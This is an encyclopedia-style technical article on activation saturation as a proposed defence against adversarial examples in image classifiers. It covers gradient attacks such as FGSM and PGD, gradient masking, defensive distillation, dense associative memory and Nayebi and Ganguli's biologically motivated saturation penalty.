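# Activation saturation as a defence against adversarial examples

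## Adversarial examples, gradient attacks and saturated units

Activation saturation is a proposed defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately changed slightly so that a neural network misclassifies them. A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through an activation function, and many of these functions flatten out when the sum is large. A unit on the flat part is saturated, and a small change in its input hardly changes its output. In 2017 Aran Nayebi and Surya Ganguli proposed training networks so that most of their units are saturated, as they argued parts of biological neurons are. Within weeks Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge replied that the trained networks only appeared robust. The attacks in the original test used the gradient, or slope, of the network's error to choose how to change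 an input, and on the saturated networks the computer had rounded that gradient to zero.

Following the dispute takes some knowledge of how the attacks operate and of what a flat activation function does to them.

### Small changes and how to measure them

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, after finding that changes too small to see could make AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the period, label a variety of photographs as ostriches. Random changes are far less effective. On MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 (pixels run from 0 to 1) reduced a small network's accuracy to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them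 correctly. Its hidden units were sigmoids, which saturate, so a saturating activation function is not a defence in itself. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that practitioners tune sigmoid networks to operate mostly on the steep, nearly linear part of the curve.

Let $x$ be an image that the classifier correctly puts in class $y$. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial sample for $x$ as a valid image $z$ that the classifier puts in a class other than $y$ and that satisfies $d(x,z) \le \epsilon$. Here $d$ is a distance and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make.

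*Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) describes three common distances for measuring perturbations. $L_0$ counts the pixels that differ, $L_2$ is Euclidean distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel. They can rank the same two perturbations differently. Adding 0.1 to every pixel of an MNIST digit gives $L_0 = 784$, $L_2 = 2.8$ and $L_\infty = 0.1$, while turning one black pixel white gives 1 for all three. The second change is therefore smaller in $L_2$ but ten times larger in $L_\infty$.

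Most experiments on saturation use $L_\infty$. Goodfellow and colleagues motivated it by the precision of digital images. An 8-bit camera discards differences below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to react to them. Later budgets for the change to each pixel are much larger, usually 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Budgets above 0.5 are not useful, because they let an attacker turn any image into uniform grey. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that budgets of this kind match real threats poorly, but they think a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

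An attacker can also look for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer, without setting a budget. Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem this way, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still does.

### What the activation function does to the gradient

Take a classifier with $L$ hidden layers, and write $h^{(0)} = x$ for the input. Each hidden layer computes

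$$z^{(\ell)} = W^{(\ell)} h^{(\ell-1)} + b^{(\ell)}, \qquad h^{(\ell)} = \phi(z^{(\ell)}),$$

where $W$ holds the weights, $b$ the biases, and $\phi$ is the activation function. A last layer without $\phi$ produces one score per class, the logits. The softmax function turns these into probabilities $p$, and the usual loss is the cross-entropy $J = -\log p_y$, which is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability.

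In training, the gradient of $J$ with respect to the weights shows how to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the pixels, to learn how to raise it. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_x J = W^{(1)\top} D^{(1)} \, W^{(2)\top} D^{(2)} \cdots W^{(L)\top} D^{(L)} \, W^{(L+1)\top} (p - e_y).$$

Here $e_y$ is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and $D^{(\ell)}$ is a diagonal matrix whose entries are the derivatives $\phi'(z^{(\ell)})$ of the units in layer $\ell$. Backpropagation computes the product from right to left, multiplying the signal that arrives at each hidden unit by that unit's derivative. *Understanding Dropout as an Optimization Trick* (2018) describes how, when a unit's input is in the saturated range during training, the signal comes out near zero and the weights below it stop learning. The gradient with respect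 to the pixels includes the same derivatives, so an attacker loses the signal at saturated units too.

The three activation functions that matter most here are

- the sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, with derivative $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$;
- the hyperbolic tangent, $\tanh(z)$, with derivative $1-\tanh^2(z)$;
- the rectified linear unit or ReLU, $\max(0,z)$, with derivative 1 for positive $z$ and 0 for negative $z$.

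| Input $z$ | Sigmoid derivative | Tanh derivative | ReLU derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.000045 | 0.0000000082 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 1 | undefined |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.071 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 0.00018 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.0000000082 | 1 |

At $z=10$ the sigmoid is 0.9999546, and multiplying that by one minus itself, 0.0000454, gives the entry in the table. Depth compounds the effect because the derivatives along a path multiply. For a path through three sigmoid units, the product is about 0.016 if every unit is at $z=0$ and roughly $10^{-13}$ if every unit is at $z=10$.

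*Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2024) distinguishes hard saturation, where the derivative is exactly zero beyond some point, from soft saturation, where it reaches zero only in the limit. ReLU saturates hard, and only for negative inputs. Sigmoid and tanh saturate softly in both directions, and the threshold for calling them saturated is a matter of convention. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) uses a derivative of 0.001, which corresponds to inputs beyond about ±6.9 for sigmoid and ±4.1 for tanh.

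A few saturated units do not stop a gradient attack. ReLU networks contain many units with zero derivative on any given image, yet they train well because, as *Comprehensive Survey of Complex-Valued Neural Networks* (2024) explains, the gradient needs only some paths through active units. Saturation must block practically all of these paths to reduce the gradient at the pixels to zero.

### Attacks that follow the gradient

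The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, treats the loss as a linear function near $x$. For a small perturbation $\eta$ the loss rises by about $\eta^\top \nabla_x J$. If no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, the best choice is to move each pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction its gradient entry points:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y)).$$

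The attacker runs the network forward once and backward once, takes the sign of each component of the gradient, multiplies the signs by $\epsilon$ and adds the result to the image. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the pixels are then clipped to their valid range. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, this made a maxout network, which is built from piecewise linear units, misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits. FGSM demonstrated how nearly linear such networks are. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM is designed to be fast, not to find the smallest perturbation, and Carlini and colleagues warn against using it as the only test of a defence.

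Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and looks at the gradient afresh before each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. In the notation of Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the $L_\infty$ version is $x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}(x_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} J(x_i,y)))$. Step by step:

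1. Start from a random point within the budget around $x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of its sign.
4. Project back: clip each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value, and to the valid range.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, and if the label has not changed, perhaps restart from another random point.

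On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01 within a perturbation budget of 0.3. Their hardest CIFAR-10 test used 20 steps of size 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.

FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so a gradient entry of $10^{-13}$ moves its pixel exactly as far as an entry of 1. The small gradients of a saturated network therefore do not stop these attacks, but an exact zero does, because the sign of zero is zero and the pixel does not move. Rounding can produce an exact zero where the true derivative is not zero. At an input of 20 the sigmoid's true derivative is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, but in single-precision arithmetic $\sigma(20)$ rounds to 1, and the formula $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ returns 0.

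The attack also supplies a defence, adversarial training, which means training the network on adversarial examples generated against its current state. Goodfellow and colleagues mixed clean images and FGSM images in equal parts and brought a maxout network's error on FGSM examples down from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a minimum over a maximum,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big],$$

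with $\theta$ standing for all the network's parameters. For each batch of training images, PGD approximates the inner maximum, and the weights then take a step that lowers the loss on the perturbed images. The choice of attack is critical. Networks that trained on FGSM examples with a large budget overfitted to them and showed no robustness to PGD. Training on PGD examples held up better, at a price: the CIFAR-10 network scored 87.3% on clean images, where ordinary training gave 95.2%. The method has lasted, and Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, still refer to it as standard adversarial training.

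### Attackers who know less

FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the architecture and weights and can compute any gradient. Black-box attacks need less information, and *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) classifies them by what the attacker needs.

In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute network, computes adversarial examples on it and tries them on the target. This can work because different networks often make the same mistakes, but it usually works less well than a direct attack. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 50.0% accuracy under seven steps of white-box PGD. It kept 64.2% when the examples came from an independently trained copy and 86.0% when they came from a copy with ordinary training.

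Score-based attacks query the target model for its class probabilities or logits. ZOO, an early attack of this kind, estimates the gradient numerically by comparing the scores of slightly different inputs. It needs no backpropagation, but on a perfectly flat plateau the scores don't change, so its estimate is also zero.

A decision-based attack uses only the network's final label. *Back in Black* (2021) rates this as the most restricted of the three attacker positions. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues starts from an image that the network already misclassifies, such as random noise, however far it is from the original. It proposes a random step at roughly constant distance from the original, then a small step towards it, and keeps the move only if the label is still wrong. Over many queries the image moves towards the original along the decision boundary, the surface where the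 predicted class changes. On an undefended MNIST network the median squared distance per pixel was 0.0036, against 0.0022 for the best gradient-based attack tested and 0.042 for FGSM. On CIFAR-10 the Boundary Attack found slightly smaller perturbations than any of the gradient-based attacks. Flat activation functions don't directly hinder the attack, because it doesn't use gradients. Brendel and colleagues had such defences in mind, and list Nayebi and Ganguli's saturated units among the simple ways to mask gradients.

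### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after a given attack within a given budget. An attack can miss an adversarial example that exists, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one, provided the attack keeps to the budget.

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on a network's true robust accuracy, and how far it exceeds the true value depends on how thorough the attack is. The same MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues scored 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, 91.8% under 100 steps, and 89.3% when each image faced 100 steps from 20 random starts. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a single network fell from 56.1% under FGSM to 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. A lower bound requires a proof that no adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget, and Carlini and colleagues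 note that such proofs are often computationally infeasible even for networks of modest size.

Without a proof of robustness, the best one can do is attack a defence harder and in more varied ways. Croce and Hein combined two improved versions of PGD, another white-box attack and a score-based attack into a fixed ensemble called AutoAttack. On more than 50 published classifiers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. Croce and Hein present it as only a minimum standard. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, lists the lowest known accuracy for each model next to its AutoAttack result, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Carlini and colleagues go further and ask for adaptive attacks, which are designed against a specific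 defence with full knowledge of how it works.

### Moving the boundary or hiding the way to it

A defence can raise measured robust accuracy by pushing the decision boundary further from the images, so that fewer adversarial examples fit within the perturbation budget. It can also raise measured accuracy without moving the boundary, by making adversarial examples harder to find. The second effect is called gradient masking when it comes from useless gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that if two defences are equally robust, but an adversarial example takes one second to compute against the first and ten against the second, robustness "has not increased".

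Saturation could in principle make a unit harder to push across its midpoint, or it could only shrink the gradient that an attacker follows. Consider a single sigmoid unit with output $\sigma(ks)$, where $s$ is the weighted sum and the gain $k$ multiplies it. Suppose $s = 0.1$ for some image. With a gain of 1, the unit is on the steep part of its curve and the derivative with respect to $s$ is 0.249. A gain of 100 puts the unit at $\sigma(10)$ and lowers the derivative to 0.0045. At a gain of 1,000, single-precision arithmetic returns zero. But in all three cases the unit crosses its midpoint once $s$ has fallen by 0.1, so the attacker doesn't need a larger change in $s$, and at high gain the output then switches almost completely from 1 to 0. Suppose instead that training leaves the gain at 1 and shifts $s$ from 0.1 to 10 without enlarging the weights that connect the unit to the pixels.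 The derivative is again tiny, but $s$ must now fall a hundred times as far to reach the midpoint.

Evidence that saturated units resist noise may not carry over to adversarial examples. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) reports that when noise is added to a tanh unit's weighted sum during training, the unit moves to the extremes of its range, where the flat slope cancels the noise. Larger weights can counter this noise because it has a fixed size and is added after the weights are applied. An adversarial perturbation is added to the pixels, so larger weights magnify it along with the rest of the input.

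Croce and Hein showed the same thing for a whole network, with the saturation at the output layer. Multiplying all the logits by a large positive constant leaves every decision, and therefore every adversarial example, unchanged. But it pushes the softmax probability of the correct class towards 1, so the factor $p - e_y$ in the gradient rounds to zero. In a published CIFAR-10 defence they tested, almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and PGD found few adversarial examples as a result. Dividing the logits by a constant restored the gradients without changing the classifier's decisions, and the same attack then gave a much lower robust accuracy.

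## 2014 to early 2017: the linearity explanation and the first nonlinear remedies

The case for flat activation functions grew out of a disagreement about why adversarial examples exist. Early explanations blamed nonlinearity, holding that deep networks bent their decision boundaries so sharply that small misclassified regions lay close to every image. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) notes that these networks were commonly thought to be highly nonlinear. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are fragile because they behave too much like linear functions, which implied that a more nonlinear network should be harder to fool.

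### Many small changes that add up

Take a single linear unit with $n$ inputs and weight vector $w$. An attacker adds a perturbation $\eta$ with no entry larger than $\epsilon$, and the unit's sum changes from $w^\top x$ to $w^\top x + w^\top \eta$. The attacker gets the largest increase by giving each entry of $\eta$ the sign of the matching weight. If the weights have average magnitude $m$, the increase is

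$$w^\top \eta = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon m n.$$

For a fixed budget $\epsilon$ per input, the most an attacker can change a unit's weighted sum grows in proportion to the number of inputs $n$. Suppose a unit looks at all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, with weights of magnitude 0.05, and the attacker may change each pixel by 0.1. The sum can then move by up to 3.9. If the attacker picks the signs of the changes at random, most of them cancel and the sum typically moves by only about 0.14, because the total of random changes grows with the square root of $n$.

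This is also why training on random noise helps so little. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on images with $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ added at random to every pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the noise.

Linear models with no hidden layers are just as fragile. A logistic regression that distinguished 3s from 7s with an error of 1.6% had an error of 99% under FGSM with a perturbation size of 0.25. Explanations that depend on depth or extreme nonlinearity can't account for this result.

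The evidence for deep networks was less direct. FGSM assumes that the loss is linear, and it succeeded in fooling them. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image along the FGSM direction, the logits of a maxout network followed nearly straight lines with a few kinks. The network misclassified the image over a wide range of step sizes, so adversarial examples filled broad regions rather than tiny pockets.

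The linearity explanation also accounted for transfer. If different networks all learn something close to the same linear classifier, one perturbation should mislead them in the same way. When adversarial examples fooled both a deep maxout network and a shallow softmax regression, the two models chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues conceded that linearity doesn't explain every shared mistake.

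Nonlinearity should help because a linear model can't be flat around each training image and still give different images different answers. A network with enough hidden units can represent such a function, though nothing in ordinary training particularly favours it. Designers had also been making networks more linear, since ReLU and maxout units are deliberately close to linear to make optimisation easier. The paper states that "models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb". In the example above, subtracting 3.9 moves a sigmoid unit whose sum is 2 past its midpoint, while a unit at 10 stays saturated.

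*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later challenged the linear explanation directly. It counted the linear pieces of a network's function along a given line through the input space. On a strict reading of the explanation, an image and its FGSM example should lie on the same piece. They did not, and the FGSM direction crossed more pieces than a random direction did. The paper concludes that this "falsifies the fundamental assumption" behind the explanation, though it still describes the explanation as one of the most widely accepted accounts of adversarial examples.

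The result rules out the strict reading. It is weaker evidence against the argument that small changes add up, because the number of linear pieces doesn't measure how much the slope changes between them. Goodfellow and colleagues had themselves plotted logits with kinks. Their argument requires only that the small changes mostly keep moving the output in the same direction, and the success of a single large FGSM step suggests that they do on ordinary networks.

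### Radial basis function networks

The most nonlinear model that Goodfellow and colleagues tested was a radial basis function (RBF) network. An RBF unit responds only near a centre $\mu$:

$$p(y=1 \mid x) = \exp\!\big((x-\mu)^\top \beta\,(x-\mu)\big),$$

where $\beta$ is a negative-definite matrix, so that the response falls off with distance in every direction. A linear unit responds more and more strongly the further an input moves along its weights. An RBF unit far from its centre is flat at zero.

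Under FGSM with a budget of 0.25, a shallow RBF network misclassified 55.4% of MNIST digits, where a softmax regression misclassified 99.9%. The RBF network's average confidence was 60.6% on clean digits but 1.2% on the adversarial digits it misclassified, compared with 97.6% for a maxout network's mistakes. The maxout network also gave some digit a probability above one half on 98.35% of Gaussian noise images, while the RBF network did so on none.

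Goodfellow and colleagues call RBF networks "naturally immune" to adversarial examples, but only in the sense that the networks have low confidence when they misclassify one. The network they tested still misclassified more than half of the perturbed digits. The attack took a single step and assumed linearity, so it was a poor test of the least linear model tested, and a stronger attack could only have raised the error.

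Shallow RBF networks also have the more basic defect of generalising badly, because a unit that responds to one image of a 7 doesn't respond to the same 7 after any significant transformation. Depth might have fixed this, and Goodfellow and colleagues tried a range of deep models with quadratic units. Every model that was nonlinear enough to resist the attack had a high training error. Flatness is a likely cause, since it stalls training as well as attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues hoped better optimisation methods might one day avoid this trade-off.

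### Charging a network for its sensitivity

Another defence is to keep the ordinary units and train the network so that small changes to its input have little effect on its output. Gu and Rigazio (2014) proposed this in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* after a simpler idea failed. They had trained an autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input, to turn adversarial digits back into clean ones, and it removed at least 90% of the errors. But an attacker can treat the autoencoder and classifier as one longer network and backpropagate through both. New attacks on this combined network needed smaller changes than attacks on the classifier alone. For the convolutional network, the average distortion fell from 0.095 to 0.038.

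Their remedy, the Deep Contractive Network, puts the sensitivity into the training objective. Ideally it would minimise

$$\sum_{i} \left( J(x_i, y_i) + \lambda \left\| \frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial x_i} \right\| \right),$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's output, the norm measures how strongly that output reacts to the pixels, and $\lambda$ sets the price of reacting. Computing this norm for a whole deep network is expensive, so Gu and Rigazio replaced it with a sum over layers,

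$$\sum_{\ell} \lambda_\ell \left\| \frac{\partial h^{(\ell)}}{\partial h^{(\ell-1)}} \right\|.$$

In the notation of the previous section, the matrix inside each norm is $D^{(\ell)} W^{(\ell)}$, the units' derivatives times their weights. Training can shrink this matrix by making the weights smaller or by moving units to where their derivative is small. For sigmoid units, the latter is saturation, and the saturation penalty of March 2017 encourages only saturation. ReLU units have a derivative of 0 or 1, so a penalty on these norms can only shrink their weights or switch them off.

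The layer-by-layer penalty lowers accuracy because it is cruder than the ideal one. A classifier has to stay sensitive to the strokes that distinguish a 3 from an 8. The ideal penalty lets an early layer react strongly to something irrelevant as long as a later layer cancels the reaction, but the sum over layers penalises the reaction anyway. Gu and Rigazio acknowledge that the layer-by-layer penalty limits the network's capacity.

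On MNIST, the penalty raised a convolutional network's error on clean digits from 0.9% to 1.2% and the average distortion of a successful attack from 0.095 to 0.106. The largest gain in distortion, from 0.084 to 0.107, came with a rise in clean error from 1.8% to 2.3%. The attack still succeeded on every digit. Training with Gaussian noise in all layers gave much of the same benefit with less computation. For one network, it gave a distortion of 0.099, compared with 0.102 for the contractive penalty, at the same clean error of 2.0%. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* describes the contractive penalty as perhaps one of the earliest defences.

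### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) objected in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* that penalties on the derivative take a lot of computation and constrain a network only very close to its training images. Their alternative left the hidden layers as they were and changed how the output layer was trained. This saturated the softmax, which cut attack success from above 95% to below 1%.

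The method divides the logits $z$ by a constant $T$, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

$$F_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l/T}}.$$

A high temperature evens the probabilities out, and a low one pushes the largest towards 1. Distillation was originally a way to train a small network to imitate a large one. In the defensive version both networks are the same size:

1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as 100.
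2. Run it on the training images at that temperature and record its probabilities. A badly written 7 might come out as 60% a 7 and 40% a 1.
3. Train a second network on these probabilities in place of the plain labels, at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

Papernot and colleagues expected the recorded probabilities to stop the second network from fitting single images too tightly. They also derived how the output reacts to pixel $j$, which in compact form is

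$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{F_i}{T} \Big( \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j} - \sum_l F_l \, \frac{\partial z_l}{\partial x_j} \Big).$$

For fixed logits, a higher temperature reduces this sensitivity. They assumed that training would store the reduction in the weights, so that it would remain when the temperature was set back to 1, and they left the formal analysis for later.

The attack used to test distillation changes a small number of pixels, at most 112, by a large amount, and uses the network's derivatives to choose them. It targeted each of the nine wrong classes for each of 100 test images. On MNIST its success rate fell from 95.89% without distillation to 0.45% at a distillation temperature of 100, and on CIFAR-10 it fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Accuracy on unmodified images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

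The paper presented its gradient measurements as a sign that the network had become smoother. Distillation increased the number of CIFAR-10 test images with a mean gradient below $10^{-40}$ from 8 to 7,908 out of 10,000. But the computations ran in single precision, which can't represent positive numbers below about $10^{-45}$, so these gradients were close to the point where the computer records zero.

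Carlini and Wagner (2016) explained what had happened in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. The derivation holds the logits fixed while the temperature rises, but in training the network learns logits about 100 times larger, so that its probabilities are still confident after the division by 100. They measured an average total logit magnitude of 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one. Step 4 removes the division, and the large logits go straight into the softmax. If the winning class used to lead another by 5, it now leads by 500, and the other class gets a probability of about $10^{-217}$, which the computer stores as zero. With one $F$ at 1 and the rest at 0, the formula for the derivative gives zero for every class.

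Returning the temperature to 1 therefore multiplies the softmax's gain by 100. Like the logit rescaling that Croce and Hein later described, this changes none of the network's decisions.

Carlini and Wagner first broke distillation with small changes to the attack, although Papernot and colleagues had written that an attacker who knew about distillation would have no clear way to exploit it. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by the temperature again before computing the gradient and slightly changed the rule for picking pixels. The modified attack reached its target class on 96.4% of MNIST images and changed 36 pixels on average, compared with 86% and 45 pixels on an ordinary network.

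A month later, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* did away with the softmax altogether. For a target class $t$, its attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus a multiple of

$$\max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

The first term is the target's deficit against the strongest other class. It reaches zero at the decision boundary, and $\kappa$ sets how far past the boundary the attacker wants to go. Larger logits make this difference larger, but they don't flatten it. The attack reached every target on every distilled network. The changes it needed in the average case were:

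| Distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| $L_2$ | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| $L_\infty$ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

The paper concludes that distillation added almost no value. That conclusion fits the MNIST results better than those for CIFAR-10, where two of the three distances rose by more than 75%, though from a very low base. Temperature was not responsible for any gain on MNIST, since its correlation with the average distance to an adversarial example was −0.05 across temperatures from 1 to 100. The older pixel-picking attack did succeed less often as the temperature rose, as in the original experiments.

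Adversarial examples also transferred from an ordinary MNIST network to a distilled one, provided the attacker pushed them well past the decision boundary by raising the confidence parameter $\kappa$. The transfer success rate neared 100% at $\kappa = 20$ when both networks were ordinary and at $\kappa = 40$ when the target was distilled.

Dividing the logits by the temperature did not make FGSM effective against defensive distillation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* cited *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) for this result but could not explain it. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) later claimed that attacks much simpler than the logit attack also bypass distillation.

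Distillation was easy to undo because the saturation was in the network's last operation, the softmax, so an attacker could ignore it and use the logits. An attacker can't bypass saturated hidden units this way, because every path from the pixels to the logits runs through them.

### Dense associative memory

In January 2017, Krotov and Hopfield (2017) proposed changing the hidden units themselves, starting from a model of memory, in *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*. In the classical network John Hopfield described in 1982, each state of the units has an energy, and the units switch one at a time so that the energy never rises. Stored patterns lie at low points, so the network can start from a damaged pattern and settle into the complete one. Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, shows that the energy is, up to a constant factor, minus the sum of the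 squared overlaps between the current state and each stored pattern.

A dense associative memory replaces the square with a steeper function. For an image with pixels $v_i$ and ten class units $x_\gamma$, the energy is

$$E(v,x) = -\sum_{\mu=1}^{K} F_n\Big(\sum_i \xi^\mu_i v_i + \sum_\gamma \xi^\mu_\gamma x_\gamma\Big), \qquad F_n(s) = \begin{cases} s^n & s \ge 0\\ 0 & s < 0.\end{cases}$$

Each of the $K = 2{,}000$ memories has weights $\xi^\mu$ for the pixels and classes, learned by backpropagation. $F_n$ is a rectified polynomial, which is zero for negative inputs and a power of the input for positive ones.

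To classify a digit, the network starts with all class units off, at −1. For each class it works out how far the energy would drop if that unit alone switched on, and passes the drop through a tanh:

$$Y_\alpha = \tanh\big[\beta\,\big(E(x_\alpha=-1) - E(x_\alpha=+1)\big)\big].$$

The model predicts the class with the largest $Y$. When the class weights are small compared with the overlap $s$, the energy drop is roughly a sum of terms $2\,\xi^\mu_\alpha F_n'(s)$, which is what a network with one hidden layer and activation function $F_n'$ computes. For $n=2$, $F_n'$ is a ReLU up to a constant factor. Krotov and Hopfield therefore treat their models with small $n$ as equivalent to ReLU networks.

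A rectified polynomial gets steeper at large inputs instead of saturating. A high power provides selectivity, somewhat as an RBF unit does. If the overlap with a memory drops from 1 to 0.9, that memory's contribution to the energy falls by 19% at $n=2$ and by 96% at $n=30$. The memories change accordingly. At low powers each one holds a stroke or fragment that several digits share, and at high powers most hold something like a whole digit. Test error on MNIST stayed between 1.4% and 1.8% for all four powers tested (2, 3, 20 and 30).

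Their first adversarial test gradually deformed a digit towards the network's second choice and stopped where the two classes tied. Each step had a fixed length, so small gradients didn't slow it down. At powers 2 and 3, the image at the tie looked like the original digit with some speckle. At power 30, it looked like a blend of two digits, or like the original with a faint second digit on top. This is consistent with the boundary having moved away from the images, but the evidence is only a few example digits per model, with no measured distances. The test also followed the gradient towards one class rather than searching for the smallest change that fools the network, so smaller changes may exist.

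In a second test, which measured transfer, they made 10,000 adversarial digits on each model and tested the other models on them. The model with $n=30$ correctly classified 97% of the digits made on the low-power models. Krotov and Hopfield suggested using it as a gatekeeper for a more accurate but more fragile network.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because each digit lay only one step past the boundary of the model that produced it. The distillation experiments had already shown that such marginal examples transfer poorly even between ordinary networks. Examples pushed further past the boundary would have been a harder test.

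Krotov and Hopfield also tested whether steep activation functions alone could produce the effect by replacing the ReLUs in an ordinary deep network with rectified polynomials. The modified networks did better than ReLU networks on adversarial images but worse than the dense associative memory. Krotov and Hopfield concluded that changing the activation function was not enough and that other parts of the training procedure also mattered.

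## March 2017: training networks into saturation

Krotov and Hopfield had concluded in January 2017 that a different activation function was not enough to protect a network. Two months later, in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) kept the standard sigmoid and ReLU functions but added a training penalty that pushed units onto the flat parts of these functions. On MNIST, the resulting networks retained more accuracy under FGSM attacks than adversarially trained networks, without training on any adversarial examples.

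Part of Nayebi and Ganguli's aim was to avoid training on adversarial examples. Neuroscientists use deep networks as models of the visual system, and Nayebi and Ganguli doubted that brains search for their own adversarial examples to learn from them. They looked instead for something in the biophysics of single neurons that might explain why the same tiny changes don't fool people.

### Dendrites as switches

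According to the linearity explanation, adversarial examples arise because each unit computes a weighted sum of many inputs, so small changes to all of them add up. Nayebi and Ganguli argued that a biological neuron can't add up so many inputs linearly. It receives most of them on its dendrites, thin branching fibres, through contacts called synapses. An active synapse changes the voltage across the nearby membrane. In a purely passive dendrite these changes spread along the fibre and add up, but real dendrites also contain ion channels that open when the voltage rises and then contribute current of their own. Nayebi and Ganguli estimated that these channels limit linear summation to between 10 and 100 synapses, and that a branch otherwise behaves like a switch with a high threshold.

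Work on pyramidal neurons, the most common excitatory cells of the cortex, supports the lower end of that range. *Can NMDA Spikes Dictate Computations of Local Networks and Behavior?* (Augusto and Gambino, 2019) reviews the best-known mechanism, which depends on a channel called the NMDA receptor. Magnesium blocks this channel until the local voltage is high enough, so inputs that arrive together on one branch help unblock each other's channels. With enough inputs, the process sustains itself and the branch produces a prolonged local spike. About 10 synapses close together, or about 20 spread over a longer stretch, can trigger one.

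Simulations give similar thresholds. In the model cell of *Glutamate-Bound NMDARs Arising from In Vivo-like Network Activity Extend Spatio-temporal Integration*, the voltage on a branch rose roughly linearly up to 15 synapses, and a spike set in above that. In a model of a human neuron from *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*, the jump came at 19 synapses. In *A simple transfer function for nonlinear dendritic integration*, inputs close together on a branch combine linearly when weak, far more than linearly at intermediate strength, and slightly less than linearly when strong, which roughly traces a sigmoid.

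However, passive dendrites don't add inputs as linearly as Nayebi and Ganguli assumed. Tran-Van-Minh, Cazé and colleagues (2015), in *Contribution of sublinear and supralinear dendritic integration to neuronal computations*, explain that neighbouring synapses on a passive dendrite produce less than the sum of their separate effects, because each active synapse raises the local voltage, which weakens the force driving current through the others. This supports the claim that linear summation is limited, but a passive dendrite's response levels off and never becomes switch-like.

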